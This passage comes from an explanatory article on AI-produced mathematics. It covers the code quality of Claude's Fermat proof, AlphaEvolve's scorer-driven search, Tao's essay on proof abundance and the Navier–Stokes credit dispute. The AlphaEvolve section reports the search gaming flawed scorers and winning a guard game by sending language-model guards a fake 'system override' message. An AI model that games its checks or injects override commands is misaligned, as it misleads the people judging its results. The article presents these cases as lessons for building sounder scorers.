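About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with Buzzard's project and published parts of the answer. The figures are Claude's own, and many are unflattering. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of a statement in another file. About a fifth of the lines in those files are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

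Much of this duplication comes from the design that made the run so fast. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file can force Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, so people working in parallel often have to wait for one another. Prove2Me avoids this by keeping each proof separate, but an agent that needs a small lemma may then miss another agent's version and write it again.

The proof also takes a lot of work to maintain. Building it from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. When the team moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with a matching version of Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs. Someone who only wants to know that the theorem is true can avoid repairs by keeping the old versions. Anyone who wants to build on the proof has to make more repairs for later versions, or have a model make them.

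Reading the whole proof is hardly practical. Even without the lines that software generated automatically, it has about 10.5 million lines. Someone who read 1,000 lines a day, 250 days a year, would need 42 years to finish. Readers also can't use the agents' comments, because Anthropic removed them before publication.

Tao's slides on IEANTN rank formal proofs by quality. Mathlib is at the top, with carefully edited proofs that others can easily reuse. The lowest rank is what he calls a "bare proof", which shows that a theorem is true but is difficult to turn into library code. Claude's proof is much closer to a bare proof than to Mathlib quality.

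To move a proof up this scale, someone usually has to make it more general. For example, the textbook that Shum is formalizing has a law about long-run averages that assumes all the random quantities are independent as a group. Mathlib's version assumes only that each pair is independent. This covers the textbook's case and many others, so Mathlib needs only one theorem.

Claude often proved only the special case it needed instead of a more general result. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers and found no mathematical errors. But some of the intermediate results apply only to Frey curves, which the proof constructs from a supposed solution of Fermat's equation. No such solution exists, so a theorem about only those curves has no use outside this proof.

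A shortcut of this kind can appear in a much smaller proof. The article about Tao's June post describes an expert's review of a theorem in algebraic geometry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had formalized. At one point the agent proved only that B is zero whenever A is zero, which was enough for the theorem. A reusable lemma would have shown that A equals B.

Buzzard is more optimistic about reuse. He told Anthropic that AI formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", since the later parts of the Fermat proof depend on many earlier layers that agents also wrote. His claim holds within the project, where agents could state each lemma in the form they needed next, but other mathematicians would often need a more general form.

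Moving even the best parts into Mathlib will take time. The library had more than 2,600 contributions waiting for attention in mid-2026, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. More than 900 of Claude's files also exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. Claude suggested that people rewrite the most useful parts, such as its work on modular curves, and use its files only as a reference.

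Buzzard's team is already adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib. He has also promised to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

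## What happens when a program scores the model's answers?

Some mathematical problems call for an object, such as an arrangement of points or a packing of shapes into a small box, instead of a proof. If a number can measure the object's quality, a program much simpler than Lean can often check that quality. A scorer is a program that gives each candidate answer a number, or a pass or fail, without human judgment. With a scorer, a computer can test thousands of a language model's ideas overnight and keep the best.

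AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches in this way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, describes how they tried it on 67 problems.

### How the search works

One of the problems is to choose as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 points. They guessed that 112 was possible, but months of attempts had failed. A scorer for this problem can count the points and reject any set that contains such a triangle. The search then runs as a loop:

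1. A person writes the scorer and a simple starting program, and describes the problem in a prompt, often with hints.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes new versions of them.
3. The computer runs each new program, which produces a set of points, and the scorer rates the set.
4. The programs with the best scores go into the next round.

After a few days, AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points. The researchers had suggested in the prompt that the best sets were probably almost symmetrical, with most of their points near the edge of the grid.

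The model rewrites programs instead of moving points because good objects often have a regular structure that a short program can describe. This is also faster, since a call to a language model is slow, but one program can test millions of candidates without another call. In what the researchers call search mode, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far.

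When a program scores the answers, the model's mistakes do little harm. Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, explains that many bad ideas score poorly and drop out, while a few odd ones help the search get out of a dead end. Weak models can therefore be useful. On one fairly simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total, but on a harder problem the small model could not find the best constructions.

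### Which problems suit it

The search works best when the score improves gradually as a candidate gets closer to the goal. One of the 67 problems was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. Two such cylinders touch if their axes are exactly 2 apart. If a scorer counted the touching pairs, nearly every arrangement would score zero, even one very close to a solution.

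The researchers instead added up (2 − d)² over all pairs, where d is the distance between two axes. A pair at distance 2.1 adds 0.01 to the total and a pair at distance 2.01 adds only 0.0001, so small improvements show up in the score. AlphaEvolve brought the total down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. That is still an approximation, and proving that an exact solution lies nearby takes a further argument. An earlier team had already given such a proof, after months of computing.

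With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the total below 0.003. This suggests that eight is impossible but does not prove it, because a search can show that an object exists by finding it but cannot rule out a better one. The same limit applies to the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best known area, but it took a separate proof by Jineon Baek to show that no sofa can have a larger area than that.

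The system also did poorly in some areas that seemed suitable for it. Tao reports that it struggled with problems about the distribution of primes, even with expert hints. It found no counterexample to any major conjecture. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that require a new idea.

### Results on the 67 problems

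According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems and matched it for 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. The improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, the record for the number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with 593.

The 36 matches are harder to interpret. The list included solved problems, for which no better answer exists, and the model had probably seen some of the answers in training. For several classical inequalities, it proposed the correct type of function within the first few attempts. Such results show that the system works but are weak evidence of whether it can discover anything.

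The researchers usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have reached any one of the results in a few months, but that the team took a day or two for each, often in fields they did not know well.

Expert advice still made a large difference. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running total of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. It reached 200 terms before its progress slowed. The researchers then suggested sequences in which the term at position m × n is roughly the product of the terms at m and n, and it reached 380 in the same amount of time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. On another problem, AlphaEvolve found a much better construction after the researchers told it only that one of that size was possible.

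### From a pattern to a proof

For a few problems, the researchers wanted a construction that worked in infinitely many cases. One was to make a Kakeya set, a set of points that contains a line in every direction, as small as possible. The points (x, y, z) have whole-number coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps round at p as a clock does at 12. A line consists of the p points one reaches by repeating the same step.

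For p = 5 there are 125 points and 31 directions, and each line has five points. If the lines had no points in common, they would need 155 points, so they have to overlap.

The researchers asked for a program that would build a Kakeya set for any p, and scored it by the average size of its sets, relative to p³, over many large primes. One of AlphaEvolve's constructions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It shows that a Kakeya set needs no more than

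p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, or 53 of the 125 points when p = 5. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement was tiny.

The scorer had tested only some primes, so the general claim still needed a proof. Deep Think, a reasoning system built on Gemini, derived the formula and wrote an informal proof. The researchers checked the formula against the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. Another DeepMind system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a stricter test than checking any number of examples.

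This did not work in four dimensions. Deep Think's formula was only approximate, so the researchers could not compare it with exact sizes, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. They had to check it by hand. They also found that Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had already published essentially the same construction, which the model may have seen in training.

For a related type of set, AlphaEvolve's construction was worse than choosing points at random. But it gave Tao the idea of combining the two approaches, and he himself proved that the combination was better than either.

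### How the search exploited weak scorers

AlphaEvolve was also extremely good at finding flaws in the scorers. Paul Erdős had asked whether there is a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Tao recalls that the first scorer treated two distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, so the scorer counted their distances as equal. The researchers changed the scorer to penalize very short sides. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

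A less obvious flaw appeared in a problem about networks, which asks for the lowest possible triangle density at each edge density. Edge density is the share of pairs of points that are joined, and triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks. The scorer plotted each one as a dot on a chart by its two densities, connected neighbouring dots with straight lines, and gave higher scores for smaller areas under the lines.

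The scorer was giving credit for networks that cannot exist, as two simple examples show. A large network whose points form two equal groups, with every pair from different groups joined, has an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9. At an edge density of 0.6, the straight line between the dots for these two networks has a height of about 0.133, but the lowest triangle density possible for a large network is about 0.142. AlphaEvolve selected networks that exploited such gaps, and its score was soon better than the theoretical optimum.

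The repaired scorer counted only the triangle densities that the submitted networks proved possible. Removing edges never creates triangles, so the three-group network shows that a triangle density of at most 2/9, or about 0.222, is possible at an edge density of 0.6. Adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density, so the two-group network shows that a triangle density of at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 is possible. The scorer used the lower figure, 0.222. This is higher than the true minimum, but AlphaEvolve could now improve its score only by supplying better networks, and it converged on the correct curve.

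Other repairs dealt with approximate calculations. In the team's first experiment, AlphaEvolve proposed very irregular functions whose integrals the scorer calculated wrongly, which produced impossibly high scores. For some later problems, the researchers wrote scorers that used exact fractions, which made the calculations slower but avoided rounding errors. For the moving sofa problem, they counted only the parts of a shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move, not just at the moments AlphaEvolve had listed. Under this rule, AlphaEvolve still found a three-dimensional sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimated 1.77 for the best earlier design.

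A scorer that relies on a language model can also misunderstand a good answer or be manipulated. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to question three guards, some of whom might lie, and then open one of three doors for a prize of up to $110. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings. AlphaEvolve quickly found questions that would have won $110 every time if the guards had followed their rules, but the guards misunderstood them and it averaged only $83. After many changes of wording, it reached an average of $110 with a message that announced a fake system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth.

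In each case, the search found answers that scored well but were not quite what the researchers wanted. They noticed some of the flaws because they knew the best possible score. On an open problem, nobody knows that score, so a modest false improvement could be mistaken for a discovery.

An unexpected score can also mean that the researchers are wrong. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, they expected AlphaEvolve to rule out every pair of constants outside a certain region, but it did not rule out some of them. The researchers had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the roots add up to zero. They corrected their conjecture, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved the new inequalities.

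### Discoveries and records in 2026

The program that a search produces can be more interesting than its score. In January 2026 Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues published a discovery about permutations, the possible orders of a set of items. According to Quanta Magazine, they had wanted pairs of permutations that maximized a certain measure of complexity. An overnight run of AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines, which Ellenberg noticed shrank to about five when the number of items was a power of 2. By studying this short version, the group found that the permutations between such a pair form a high-dimensional cube, a structure that the scorer had not rewarded and nobody had been looking for.

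Finite examples can also strengthen general theorems. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes structures found with AlphaEvolve that improve results on how hard certain optimization problems are to solve even approximately. In May, Google DeepMind (2026) listed further records, including better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. In the same piece, Tao said that he and other mathematicians can now quickly test a proposed inequality for counterexamples before trying to prove it.

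Researchers can also use scorers to test models on unsolved problems without requiring a proof. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark that does this, using fixed programs to check every submission. Its results are reliable only if those programs are harder to exploit than the first polygon scorer.

In January 2026 Tao also announced a public database of mathematical constants whose exact values are mostly unknown. Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao (2026), in *A curated collection of optimization constants*, list the best lower and upper bounds for each. By June, other researchers had beaten several of AlphaEvolve's records. The four below come from problems about sums and differences:

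| Constant | Better bounds are | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidon set autocorrelation | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.502862 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |
| Sum-difference | Higher | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.174074 |
| Four-slope sum-difference | Higher | 1.61226 | 1.668 | 1.674734 |

AlphaEvolve's results were therefore often good starting points rather than the best possible answers. For the third constant, Georgiev and colleagues report that mathematicians had already reached about 1.173 with methods closer to the original human ones. But Damek Davis, one of the database's maintainers, tried several other optimization methods on the first record in 2025 and could not beat it.

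The database's maintainers check that each new bound is plausible but do not certify it, and they mark the least verified bounds with an asterisk. In the unit distance problem, for example, Erdős's conjecture implied an exponent of 1. After OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture in May, the database listed a lower bound of 1.014 and an unverified one of 1.03583. Entries can also go out of date quickly. In June the best upper bound for the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2.371339, and in October OpenAI's method reduced it to 2.25.

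## What does a correct proof still lack?

A correct proof shows that a theorem is true, but it may be unreadable or fail to credit the people whose ideas it uses. Its method may also have uses elsewhere that no one has noticed. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture he gave in July 2026, Tao argues that mathematicians should give more credit for fixing these problems and less for being first to prove a theorem.

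Tao compares the present with the years from about 1900 to 1930, when paradoxes in set theory made mathematicians write down assumptions they had left unstated. That work produced the precise rules that made proof assistants possible. He thinks mathematicians now have to be equally explicit about their values, such as what counts as a contribution and who deserves credit for it.

### Five goals

Tao begins with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible. He then looks for ways to meet this goal that would still disappoint mathematicians, and adds a requirement to rule out each one.

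| Goal | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Solve problems | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands them |
| Also explain them clearly | Other mathematicians do not take them up |
| Also have the community digest and accept them | They stay in journals in their first, awkward form |
| Also build them into the standard theory of the field | Tao leaves this open |

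Digesting a result means explaining it, connecting it to known theory and making it usable by others. Authors can help by describing their false starts and how they found the main idea, but other people still have to spend time on the result. Tao would let journals use AI to filter out submissions with missing attribution or inadequate verification, but he thinks they still need human referees.

Tao also warns that a proof can be too smoothly written to learn from. As a young man, he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out.

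The last goal takes longest. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find a better proof and teach the result to students. Tao considers this the most valuable stage, partly because many applications become possible only after it. Language models also depend on this work, because developers train them on textbooks and theories that earlier mathematicians reworked.

### Why the goals used to advance together

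Mathematicians rarely had to spell out these goals, because progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Solving a hard problem often required inventing a technique, which other researchers then learned, taught to students and applied to new problems. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable sign of how well the field was doing.

Tao expects this to break down through Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He thinks AI makes the problem worse for two reasons. Generative models are designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. AI companies also profit from results that are easy to announce, such as solved problems.

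A supervisor may give a doctoral student a problem mainly to teach the student a method. If a model solves it in an afternoon, the field has the same theorem but the student has not learned the method.

A count of theorems can miss the most important part of a discovery, even when people do all the work. Bessis gives one of his own theorems as an example in *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay that Tao cites. Its statement and proof were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

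### Proof abundance

Tao uses "proof abundance" for a time when proofs are produced faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. He expects backlogs at every stage: unverified proofs, verified proofs without a readable write-up, papers not yet refereed, and published results that no one has yet fitted into the rest of the subject.

Suppose the mathematicians in a field can fully absorb ten new results a month. If they prove twelve, the backlog grows by two a month. If models raise the number to 200, it grows by 190, and the mathematicians still absorb only ten. Those ten may be better, because there are more to choose from, but somebody has to pick them out without studying all 200.

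Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce. Tao acknowledges that papers were already getting longer and referees were overworked before modern AI, so language models are adding to an old problem.

### Explaining the Jacobian counterexample

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows how much can be missing from a result that anyone can check. Levent Alpöge announced it on 20 July 2026, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. The map takes three complex numbers x, y and z to three others:

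a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, a nonzero constant as the conjecture requires. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) describe a check in the proof assistant Isabelle and note that Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement.

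The check does not explain why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) explains that the formulas look like a "massive miracle". The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and here all of them are zero. Each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

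Someone had already posted a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it with fewer coincidences and less algebraic geometry. His version relies on the fact that a complex polynomial that is never zero must be constant. He can therefore ignore the 1,329 coefficients and show only that the determinant is never zero, which means that the map is reversible near every point. He also replaces the space of triples (x, y, z) with an equivalent shape in five dimensions.

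A little algebra reveals what the formulas are doing. For any target (a, b, c), consider the equation

cw³ − 2w² + bw − 2a = 0

If the map sends a point with x ≠ 0 to this target, then w = y + 1/x is a root of the equation. Conversely, every root that is not repeated comes from exactly one such point. A cubic equation can have three roots, so three points can go to the same target, and the map is not reversible as a whole. It is still reversible near each point, because each of these roots moves only slightly when the target does.

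For the target (−1/4, 0, 0), the equation becomes −2w² + 1/2 = 0, whose roots, −1/2 and 1/2, come from the second and third points listed above. The first point has x = 0 and replaces the root that disappeared when c became zero.

A reader who knows this can explain the counterexample to someone else and ask whether other equations lead to similar ones. It is still surprising that three unrestricted numbers describe the roots so neatly. Other explanations are less complete. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of variables appear in the formulas but leaves the coefficients as an open problem.

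Tao published his version one day after the announcement. But this case was unusually easy because it involved three lines of formulas about a famous conjecture. A comparable explanation of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take far more work.

### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September Tao and 24 other Fields medallists directed a similar argument at the AI companies in a declaration that Tao posted on his blog. The medallists include Pierre Deligne, Maxim Kontsevich, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska. They wrote the declaration in about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely. Within another week it had over 7,000 signatures.

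The medallists describe famous problems as landmarks. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified until they could teach them to students. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks. The medallists say these companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, identified the new methods or cited earlier work.

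They fear that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They argue that unless mathematicians are willing to develop the models' ideas, those ideas will never become part of the subject, and mathematicians will stop passing on knowledge to one another. They also accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding. They call for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society, but do not propose a specific rule.

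Four days later, Henry Cohn made a related but more practical case in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work that hurried code creates later. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has technical debt in the literal sense, because updating it for a new version of Lean takes thousands of repairs.

Cohn explains that mathematicians publish open problems to invite others to work on them. Whoever takes one up benefits from other people's judgment about what is worth trying, and in return helps them understand the solution. Cohn spent years on a problem that Viazovska eventually solved. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution gave him many new things to work on.

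A solution is much less useful if nobody else can follow it. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. Cohn writes that even if the proof is valid, it has had little of the impact one would hope for, because other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it.

He finds that models often produce "math slop," solutions that may be correct and original but are cryptic, badly motivated and full of unnecessary calculation. People often write first drafts like this too, but they usually try to improve them. Cleaning up someone else's slop is unpleasant and earns little credit. Cohn expects that to change, perhaps quickly.

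### Mathematicians who disagree

Timothy Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and his own childhood supports one of the medallists' main points. In Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those numbers:

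1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He noticed that nth powers always end in a constant row, whose value is 1 × 2 × … × n. This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials much better when he studied them later.

Gowers refused to sign because the medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. He thinks this describes some mathematicians well, while others, including himself, seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their attitude was wrong. The models may be a greater threat to this group, because the models take over the part of the work they most enjoy.

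He also disclosed that OpenAI has given him free early access to models but has never paid him. The models' success has hurt his research programme in Cambridge, which tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it.

Jeremy Avigad is more hopeful. In *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad 2026), he advises mathematicians to attempt harder problems and "think bigger thoughts". He says AI has so far solved open problems by combining available techniques, and he doubts that this will work for every interesting question. He wrote this in early October, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

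Avigad's example of a bigger thought is Bernhard Riemann's lecture on the foundations of geometry, which introduced the general idea of a curved space with any number of dimensions. Einstein used that idea decades later in general relativity. No training program could have rewarded Riemann's choices at the time, because their benefits were too widespread and too far in the future. This is a good argument against relying on automatic scores, but it does not show that a model could never have such an idea.

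Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disputes the medallists' view of understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he predicts that their objections "will not age well". He points out that standards of understanding have changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI's proof may also take many mathematicians.

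The medallists write that the people who control AI will largely determine whether it helps or harms mathematics. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, finds no argument for this claim in the declaration. He expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics, including many that today's economists cannot foresee, but he is disturbed that fewer economists may carry the field's ideas in their heads.

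### OpenAI's case

OpenAI says it publishes its results mainly to help scientists advance research and to show the public how fast AI is improving. Even a badly written proof serves the second purpose. If the company had withheld its Navier–Stokes solution until the exposition was good, mathematicians would have learned later how capable its models had become.

Sophie Huiberts, a mathematician who works on optimization, thinks this falls well short of what authors owe their readers. In *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026), she writes that anyone who proves a theorem must explain which steps are new and which are known. She judges OpenAI's release of 6 October by the ordinary standards for papers and calls its manuscripts "easy rejects", citing missing attribution, hard-to-follow proofs and code that OpenAI promised but left out. She adds that some ChatGPT users had already found some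 of the results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published them.

OpenAI changed its approach later that month. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to understand three new results, and these experts recommended a different way of releasing each one. OpenAI thus partly accepted the critics' point that a proof is not yet a finished contribution. However, academics still have to do most of the explaining, and the company still chooses how much raw material to produce.

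### Documented harms and forecasts

Some of the harms that worry the medallists have already happened. Many of the models' solutions in First Proof had poor citations, unchecked proofs have piled up on the Erdős database, and the users Huiberts mentions lost the chance to announce their own results.

The more serious warnings are that students will learn less and that mathematicians will abandon a subject after a model solves its best problems. It is too early to know whether either will happen. Duminil-Copin's account of what he gained from failing to prove a conjecture makes such losses plausible, but one mathematician's experience cannot show how common they will be.

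In two encouraging examples, specialists joined Liam Price in explaining ChatGPT's solution to Erdős problem 1196, and Ravi Vakil's group learned from a model's proof of a simpler case. Both involved experts who already cared about the question, but most of the results in a release of several hundred papers may not have such experts.

Models could take over some of the explaining too. Tao expects their exposition to improve considerably, and nothing about the cubic equation behind the Jacobian counterexample suggests that only a person could have found it. Unlike a printed paper, a model can also answer a reader's questions. One way to test such explanations is to see whether readers can use the method on a new problem, since fluent text may make them feel they understand more than they do.

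Tao's last two goals are for other mathematicians to accept and use a result, so a model cannot complete them alone. Cohn argues that people still need to understand theorems even if models can apply them, because without understanding they cannot work out what to ask. This is true of many applied problems today, but models may become better at helping people choose their questions. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether one values human understanding for its own sake or mainly for what it makes possible.

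### Who answers for a proof

Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attribution. He would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if Lean has accepted it.

Authors can follow the rule without knowing every line of a proof. For example, people who prove a theorem with a long computer calculation can still explain why the calculation is enough. Applied too broadly, though, the rule would have stopped Price from sharing his solution, which was useful because experts saw it. It works better for journals, as long as people can post unexplained proofs elsewhere with clear labels.

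The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands, gives more detailed guidance. Its authors published it in June 2026 with 23 recommendations for mathematicians, organizations, funders and policymakers, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. As Tao quotes them, the main rules for individual mathematicians are:

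- **Disclosure:** Authors should report their use of language models, proof assistants and other software in a section of the paper. Referees should also disclose how they used AI, if the publisher allows it.
- **Reviewing:** Authors should make a referee's work easier by giving complete references and, where practical, formal proofs.
- **Authorship:** Credit and responsibility belong to people, never to automated systems.
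- **Attribution:** Because models are bad at naming their sources, authors must make an active effort to find them. If they cannot, they should state this in the paper.

Tao follows the first rule in his own essay. He reports using AI to search the literature, make diagrams, autocomplete text and convert his slides into a paper. He worries most about authors who hide their use of AI to avoid criticism, which strict disapproval of AI could encourage.

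### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, a disagreement over the Navier–Stokes problem tested these principles. Proving any one of four statements would settle the official problem. In A and B, fluid motion always stays smooth. In C and D, it can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even if any outside force on the fluid is smooth. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D.

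Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been privately collaborating on the same approach, using models from both companies. They had proved that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI gives its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster gives his in a public statement, and Quanta Magazine reports the order of the announcements.

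| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15–22 August | Alpöge and Buckmaster obtain their Euler result and check it in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 1 September | OpenAI's researchers hear a rumour that two Millennium problems have been solved, and set their agents to work | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster tells an OpenAI mathematician that he and Alpöge will soon publish | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents find a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours | OpenAI |
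| 6 September | OpenAI's researchers discuss a joint release with Buckmaster | Both |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof, 12 hours after Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their results | Quanta Magazine |

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI's researchers first told him they had simply given a model the problem, and that he learned only during the conversation how much a team had guided it. OpenAI's published account describes a good deal of guidance. Its researchers assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, added easier problems, and passed useful ideas between groups. After a group of nearly 100 agents had solved a version of the Euler problem without an outside force, the researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes. The group that found the final proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

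Buckmaster also says that OpenAI's use of an outside force immediately made him suspicious, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. OpenAI replies that it tried all four official versions of the problem. Versions C and D allow such a force, so agents working on them could have reached this approach without inside knowledge. This makes the overlap less surprising, but it doesn't show where the ideas in the proof came from.

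The most serious question is whether OpenAI trained its model on the sessions in which Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, its programming agent. Buckmaster says he asked the company and got no answer. He does not claim that it did. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It adds that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data derived from their use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the training data.

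The two sides also describe the offer of 6 September differently. OpenAI says it proposed a simultaneous release that would recognize the pair's priority. According to Torres's summary of Buckmaster's statement in *No. 025* (2026), one proposal was for Buckmaster to write up the Navier–Stokes result himself and leave out Alpöge, because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. OpenAI's account does not mention this proposal. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied any ties to other research.

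The earlier history is less disputed. The European Mathematical Society (2026) observed that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Buckmaster likewise credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea behind his work. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

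OpenAI followed the Leiden rules more closely on disclosure than on authorship. It published the number of agents, the time they took and the approximate amount of text they generated, and it acknowledged its uncertainty about user data. But the paper lists the company as its author, so readers cannot tell from the byline which people take responsibility for the proof or could give the talk that Tao's rule requires.

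Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge wanted to spend weeks making their proofs readable but felt pressure to publish. He apologized for the result and called their Euler write-up "AI slop". Lean had already accepted the proof, so the rush hurt the explanation but not the correctness. The mathematician Olga Holtz, whom Torres quotes, wrote that Lean verification also "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

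Torres relays a second allegation from someone else's post. Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believe that OpenAI's Astra model absorbed their ChatGPT discussions before it produced a non-sofic group, one of the August results. Torres suggests that the two cases form a pattern, but nobody has established either allegation.

The mathematical contest continued in November. According to Shaw (2026), in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*, Buckmaster and Alpöge said that a new write-up, again produced with AI, closed a loophole in OpenAI's proof. That month OpenAI also expanded its free ChatGPT programme to up to 200,000 researchers. OpenAI says in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that by default it does not train models on data shared through the programme. Researchers using other accounts still need to check their settings before entering an unpublished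 idea.

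## How reliable are models where answers are harder to check?

The record in mathematics could support three claims about other kinds of work. There is strong evidence that people who can check answers get reliable results from an unreliable model. There is good evidence that models improve at tasks for which developers can train them with an automatic check. The evidence is mixed for the boldest claim, that the ability they gain from this training carries over to tasks without such a check.

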